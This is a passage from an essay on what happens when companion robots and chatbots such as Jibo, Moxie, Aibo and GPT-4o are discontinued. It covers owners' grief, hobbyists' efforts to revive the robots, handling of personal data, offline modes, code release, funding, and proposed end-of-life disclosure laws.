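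*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) presents the protest as grief driven by attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. Wu's figures suggest the protest was both, and also a dispute over who gets to decide. Lai found that posts complaining of lost choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about rights (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief or betrayal. Jibo's owners may have had mixed motives too. They had paid about $900 for a product, and Kenneth Williams spoke of expecting purchases to last.

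In 2026, GPT-4o users had 15 days' notice of a firm retirement date, which changed what they could do but perhaps not how they felt. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement. OpenAI had also tried a kind of farewell when it presented GPT-5, asking GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. The eulogy became part of the dispute, whereas Jibo's farewell had moved some of its owners.

### What carries over from Jibo

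In all these cases, a company could end a one-sided attachment by changing or stopping a service, and people who knew they were dealing with a machine were still upset. Jibo's staff had written its character, so every owner knew the same robot, with the same love of penguins, and members of the Facebook group could miss it together. A chatbot user, by contrast, can develop a persona that nobody else has met. One user in Lai's study insisted that a companion called Rui was "not Rui" without GPT-4o.

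People also tell chatbots things they may tell nobody else. Some of the Reddit users in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study said a chatbot was the only place where they could safely explore their gender identity, sexuality or mental health. But Jibo could not hold an open-ended conversation, and it often stood where the whole family could hear it. Its owners mostly missed being greeted and having it around, so the findings about lost confidants are a poor guide to their experience.

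Soulmate's users could try to rebuild a persona elsewhere from saved text, but Jibo's owners could not move its gaze, voice and dancing to another device. They did still have the robot's body, though. Yang and colleagues cite a four-year study of 19 families with a robot that had helped their children learn to read. Eighteen kept the robot after the children had outgrown it, and some went on charging it or gave it a place of honour, so Sammy Stuard's plan to put his Jibo on a shelf was apparently quite normal.

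### Is it bereavement?

Yang and colleagues call such experiences "robotic bereavement", the grief of someone who involuntarily loses access to a robot with which they had formed a significant bond. The term presupposes that such a bond exists, which some researchers doubt anyone has shown.

Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, argue that studies of robots use "attachment" far too loosely. In developmental psychology, an attachment figure is someone a person seeks out for comfort when frightened or unwell, and whose support gives them the confidence to explore. Liking a robot, trusting it and being sorry to lose it are not enough. Khan and Blagrove also describe a separate tie, an affective social bond, which requires that the person prefer this particular partner when a comparable one is available, and that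 the partner measurably affect the person's bodily state, for example by reducing stress. They agree with earlier reviewers that no current human–robot relationship has met the standard for attachment.

Nobody has tested Jibo's owners in this way. Williams talked to his robot every day while he was out of work, and he might have been seeking comfort, but he might equally have been enjoying a routine. Owners who bought second-hand Jibos may have wanted spare parts, or may have been just as happy with a replacement as with the original. Some GPT-4o users come closer to meeting the first requirement of attachment, because they said they turned to the model when they felt anxious or depressed, but this evidence comes from their own public statements, not from observations of their behaviour.

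The objection is sound about attachment in the technical sense, but it does not settle whether owners grieved. People can be deeply saddened by losing a home or a job, and neither would pass Khan and Blagrove's tests. There is no good reason to doubt that Christal White was sad when she said that her heart broke. "Grief" seems a fair word for what some owners described, especially Van Camp. "Bereavement" implies something closer to the death of a person, with effects that may last for months or years, and none of these studies followed people long enough to find such effects.

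## Keeping the robots running, and what a maker owes

Some owners tried to keep their Jibos working without the company. Their difficulties show what a maker would have to provide for a robot to keep working after its service ends.

### What owners and hobbyists tried

In June 2019 a small group of owners was trying to reverse engineer Jibo's software, hoping to host its files and code on their own servers, but The Verge reported that they hadn't got far. Others emailed SQN, the investment firm that then owned Jibo's assets. One said that its managing partner, Ryan McCalley, had replied that the company was "retooling" and "looking to emerge soon". Even if the reply was genuine, it didn't give owners a date or any technical help.

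The company had promised a developer kit that would let outsiders write programs for the robot, but according to Hackaday, it never really materialised. The company's code on GitHub mostly exchanged messages with its servers and did little with the robot's hardware. Readers also wondered whether Jibo's Nvidia processor would run only software the maker had approved.

Hackaday hoped that hobbyists would pick up abandoned Jibos cheaply in thrift stores, but one reader complained that eBay sellers still wanted far too much. A second-hand Jibo could supply parts for a broken one, but it relied on the same servers.

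Guilherme Martins got a Jibo moving again by replacing its computer. By the time he started, the company had removed the developer kit's downloads from its website. According to Hackaday, he opened the robot without spoiling its shape and found a motor and position sensors at each of its three joints. He wired these to new controllers and fitted a LattePanda, a small Windows computer, inside. One program animated the eye and another ran the motors. He then mounted the robot on a mechanical arm to give it more movement. The rebuilt robot kept Jibo's body but lost the original software, which had produced the greetings and opinions that owners liked.

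People who got in touch may have achieved as much as those who did the technical work. Rich Sadowsky, Jibo's former security chief, told Xconomy that so many people responded to news of the farewell that MIT began to think harder about supporting owners' robots. But neither MIT's licence nor its later lending programme covered ordinary owners.

Reverse engineering has since become much faster. In 2026 Humphries, in *You Bought It, They Bricked It*, described using an AI coding system to reproduce the program that controls Apple's discontinued AirPort routers. The system compared recordings of the original program with the messages that program exchanged with the routers, wrote a replacement, and tested it on six models. Humphries estimates that a person could repeat the work in four or five days, compared with months using manual methods.

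Reviving Jibo would be harder. Humphries could record Apple's program at work and check each guess against a working router. Jibo's owners can no longer record their robots' traffic, as they could have in 2019 while the servers were running. They would also need to replace the speech recognition that Google provided.

### Whether affection adds to what a maker owes

In *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*, Jeffrey Van Camp argued that makers of connected products owe users proper communication, time to prepare and a way to get their personal data back. He thought this was especially important for products designed to form emotional bonds. He wrote that these products work only if people give them a small piece of themselves, so their makers should show more respect and compassion when shutting them down.

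This seems right, at least about how a service should end. Unlike a thermostat maker, Breazeal's company designed its robot to be liked, and it could foresee that an abrupt ending would hurt some people. That is a good reason to warn them early and end the service gently.

It is a weaker reason to keep the service going indefinitely. Some adults Yang and colleagues surveyed about Moxie thought that continuing would only prolong an unhealthy attachment. Some parents suggested measures such as a managed phase-out and a counsellor to help children through it.

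Other participants thought the company owed little because it was a business and nothing lasts forever. Kenneth Williams also understood that gadgets come and go. But a buyer can know that a company might fail without knowing how long its robot is likely to work. When Van Camp toured Jibo's offices in 2017, he asked whether the company had enough money for years of development, and staff told him it was well funded. The company laid off employees a couple of months later. An ordinary customer was unlikely to learn more than a reporter who had asked, and children such as Maddy had not agreed to any purchase.

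### Notice

Jibo's owners never received a notice giving a shutdown date, although an email to every customer would have cost almost nothing. The decision to close the servers was uncertain, so a firm date might have proved wrong. SQN could still have promised a minimum warning, such as three months, before switching anything off.

Van Camp also objected to the robot announcing its own shutdown. He could think of no "more troubling, sad, or confusing way" to tell owners, because the robot would be working one minute and declaring itself dead the next. Kuri's maker, he noted, had at least told its community about the shutdown on a blog.

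His complaint is fair, though the message was less of a surprise on some robots, where the owner had to press a new menu button to hear it. The message could also reach people whose email addresses the company didn't have. But in a home with children, a child might hear it before any adult did. Writing to the adults first would have solved most of the problem.

Moxie's maker, Embodied, told parents more. Its *Closing FAQs* warned that the robot would probably stop working within days and offered a letter to help explain this to children. The FAQs also said that the terms of service let the company stop at any time without notice, and that it was giving notice as a courtesy. But the servers ran until 30 January 2025, more than seven weeks after Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported the closure. Families could have used those weeks better if they had known about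 them at the start.

### Personal data

Jibo uploaded its photographs to the company's cloud, and the company never wrote to owners about getting them back. A download tool would have taken some engineering, and the company would have needed to check who was asking for the photographs, since the robot might have photographed a whole family and its visitors.

Moxie shows why deleting everything isn't a complete answer. Embodied promised to delete personal data when it dissolved, but said that a buyer would receive the data and decide how to use it. A new company, Moxie Robots, later acquired the rights to the robot. Moxie Robots says in its FAQ that it did not receive the old data, so a revived Moxie does not remember the child or their past conversations.

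That protected families from a stranger getting their children's conversations, but it also removed part of what made the robot theirs. Embodied could have avoided the choice by giving each family a copy to keep or load into a revived robot. Moxie Robots now lets customers export their data. EU data protection law already gives people a right to move their data between services, though Yang and colleagues consider the technical means underdeveloped.

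### A mode that works offline

Jibo could apparently recognise familiar people without its servers, so the greeting that owners valued may have needed little more than a stored phrase. A modest offline mode might have preserved much of what they liked.

It would still have required months of work from a company that was losing its staff, and full conversation would have required more. Yang and colleagues recommend designing companion robots from the start with three levels of service: all features with an internet connection, fewer on a home network, and basic companionship with no connection. One participant in their survey suggested that Moxie could have played pre-recorded responses once the company knew it was going bankrupt.

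Makers may also be too quick to call an offline mode impossible. Embodied told parents in an FAQ that Moxie's cloud services could not be replicated locally. Within weeks, its chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, announced a plan to let people run the robot from a server at home.

However, processing on the robot does not give owners full control. Davis (2026), in *SwitchBot Kata Friends AI Pet Review*, liked the expressive on-device features of a $700 robot pet but thought the maker had ruined it by locking other features behind a subscription. He ended up discussing mortality with his child, even though the company was still in business.

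### Releasing the code

Sadowsky objected to releasing Jibo's code because owners would have had to protect their robots from hackers by themselves, which he considered unsafe for their privacy. Jibo had cameras and microphones and stood in kitchens and bedrooms. Publishing its code would have helped intruders look for flaws. It would also have helped owners repair them, but most owners would not have been able to.

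Keeping a robot's code private doesn't make the robot safe. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reported that a researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, could reach 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all the active robots of a company still in business. One set of servers had exposed every home at once, a danger that separate servers in each home would reduce. But a working company can fix a flaw after someone reports it, while a robot whose maker has closed may stay vulnerable for as long as it remains online.

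Sadowsky's concern was therefore a good reason not to publish everything and do nothing more, but there were safer options. Humphries proposes that a maker leaving the market should publish a stable way to control the device and give its owner authority over it. Each device could have its own key and require someone to be physically present to change its settings, so the maker would not need to reveal shared passwords. The proposal excludes functions that truly depend on a remote service. Jibo's maker could have given owners control of the robot's head movements and camera this way, and another speech service could have replaced the original.

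The company might not have been free to release the code anyway. SQN had a lender's claim on the company's property, so the volunteers would presumably have needed SQN's agreement. Code licensed from other firms could have caused similar trouble.

Embodied released OpenMoxie, software for owners. A family had to connect its robot to Wi-Fi, wait up to an hour for an update, and then install a server program on a home computer. A robot that didn't get the update before the company's servers shut down could not use OpenMoxie. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* offered no customer support, future fixes or guarantee of security, and referred questions to a Reddit forum.

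Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* warned that many users might have missed the update or been unable to complete the setup. Yang and colleagues are harsher, calling the project damage control because it asked families to solve a problem the company had created. That seems too severe, since the company had almost no money left and technically capable owners did get a way to keep their robots. But the criticism is fair when it comes to the other owners. Embodied could have tested and explained the software while it still had staff to help.

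Moxie Robots, which Kush Taneja founded in 2025, offers an easier way to reactivate an old robot for $39 a month or $348 a year. It estimates that about 5% of the robots cannot be reactivated in the normal way because they missed an update in 2022. The company points out that it received none of the money people had paid Embodied. The robots still need an internet connection, so families who return depend on a company's servers again.

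### Money for servers and refunds

Jibo's servers kept running after the company closed because SQN, and later NTT Disruption, chose to pay for them. Van Camp suggested that SQN might have done so "out of kindness or obligation". Owners had no fund to rely on, and the cost of running the servers is not public. A participant in Yang and colleagues' study suggested that customers pay $10 a month to keep such a service running. At that rate, two years would have cost $240 per robot, more than a quarter of Jibo's $899 retail price.

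Refunds would have been much more expensive. Repaying the full retail price on 6,000 robots, roughly the number ordered in the presale, would have cost about $5.4 million. A partial refund that fell with the robot's age would have been more reasonable, since many people had already used theirs for a year or more. Embodied said it could not refund anyone. It promised only that, if someone bought the company or its assets, it would try to give priority to people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days. Parents who had borrowed to buy the robot had to contact the lender about their remaining payments.

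The strongest practical objection to these duties is that a bankrupt company has nothing left to pay with. Several of Yang and colleagues' participants asked who would fund a service after the company behind it failed. Putting customers' claims first would also take money from creditors. In the comments on Slashdot's *Startup Set To Brick $800 Kids Robot Is Trying To Open Source* (2024), one reader wanted a failing company to pay for the release of its repair materials and code before paying its creditors. Another replied that creditors include anyone who has supplied the company with goods or services, and that they have done nothing wrong.

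### Meeting the duties before launch

Much of the objection disappears if a company makes arrangements while it still has money. In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang and colleagues suggest that before a companion robot goes on sale, regulators could require insurance, money held by a third party, or a written plan for handing over the service. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports recommends in *How to Build Long lived Connected Products* (2025) that makers set a minimum supported life, budget for it when pricing the product, and print it on the packaging.

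Jibo's company had venture capital and three years of preparation, enough to plan for a shutdown. It could have built the data download and the offline mode before launch, and agreed in advance with its lender, SQN, on what owners would receive. Any money set aside to run the servers would have had to be legally protected from SQN, which could otherwise have taken it with the rest of the company's property.

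These measures would have cost money. The robot was already expensive, late and missing promised features, and money held in reserve could not have been spent on fixing those problems. Some small companies might never launch if they had to fund several years of service first. But when a robot is meant to become part of a family, a maker that can't afford to guarantee even a short period of service should at least tell buyers so before they pay.

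Sony's Aibo shows that a company can stop selling a robot and still support its owners. Sony first sold the robot dog in 1999, later discontinued it, and launched a new version in 2018 that can connect to a cloud service. On 25 June 2026, Sony announced that sales in Japan would end when stocks ran out but that it would keep providing parts and repairs, as The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026) reported. It still planned to market Aibo in the United States at that point. By late November, the robots had sold out and Sony no longer made them, according to ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026).

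Sony also accepts Aibos from people who can no longer keep them. It repairs and upgrades the robots, then places them in hospitals and other facilities. Yoshiyuki Katsuno, who runs the programme, said that owners feel as if they are sending off their own child.

The comparison with Jibo is a little unfair, because Sony is a large company with other income, and ending sales is much easier on owners than ending a service. It is also unclear how long the repairs and cloud service will last. Still, the adoption programme gives owners somewhere to send a robot they don't want to throw away, which a refund would not.

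### The law in late 2026

American law has so far dealt more with telling buyers how long a product will last than with making it last. *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), a study by staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, examined the manufacturers' web pages for 184 connected products and found that 163 (88.6%) did not say how long the software would be supported. A Google search did not turn up a support period for 124 of them. Two pages promised "lifetime" support, although the makers' support pages showed that updates for one device would end in 2028 and that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021.

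The staff limited each search to three minutes, as a hurried customer might, so they may have missed information that was available elsewhere. They examined household products such as toasters and robot vacuums, not social robots. They concluded that failing to disclose the support period could, depending on the facts, violate federal warranty law or the ban on unfair and deceptive practices. This is a staff opinion and does not create a new rule.

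Consumer Reports drafted a law for states to copy, the *Model Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Act* (2025). It would make manufacturers disclose how long they will provide technical support, security updates and bug fixes. In a survey that the organisation cites in *The Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Law* (2025), 72% of Americans who had bought smart devices supported mandatory disclosure.

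Several states have considered bills of this kind:

- In New York, the State Assembly's *Connected consumer product end of life disclosure act* (2026) was introduced in February and advanced to a third reading. An AI-written summary by the tracking service BillTrack50 says that manufacturers would have to state a minimum support period at the point of sale. They would also have to notify owners six months before support ended and again on the day, and list the features that would be lost.
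- In Massachusetts, a committee reported the Senate's *An Act relative to consumer connected devices* (2026) on 22 July. Its House counterpart went into a study order on 24 August, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. BillTrack50 summarises a Massachusetts proposal under which a maker could extend its stated support period after a sale but not shorten it.
- In California, Consumer Reports supported SB 898, a bill based on its model.

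Six months' warning would have helped Jibo's owners a great deal, but only if someone had still been there to give it. The original company closed before the farewell message went out, and Embodied said it lost its funding at the last minute. A support period stated when the robot is sold is more useful in such cases because buyers see it before the company gets into trouble, but an insolvent company may be unable to keep that promise.

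Yang and colleagues found that new laws on AI companions in California and New York mainly address chatbots, and that no jurisdiction had given owners of companion robots a legal right to repair them.
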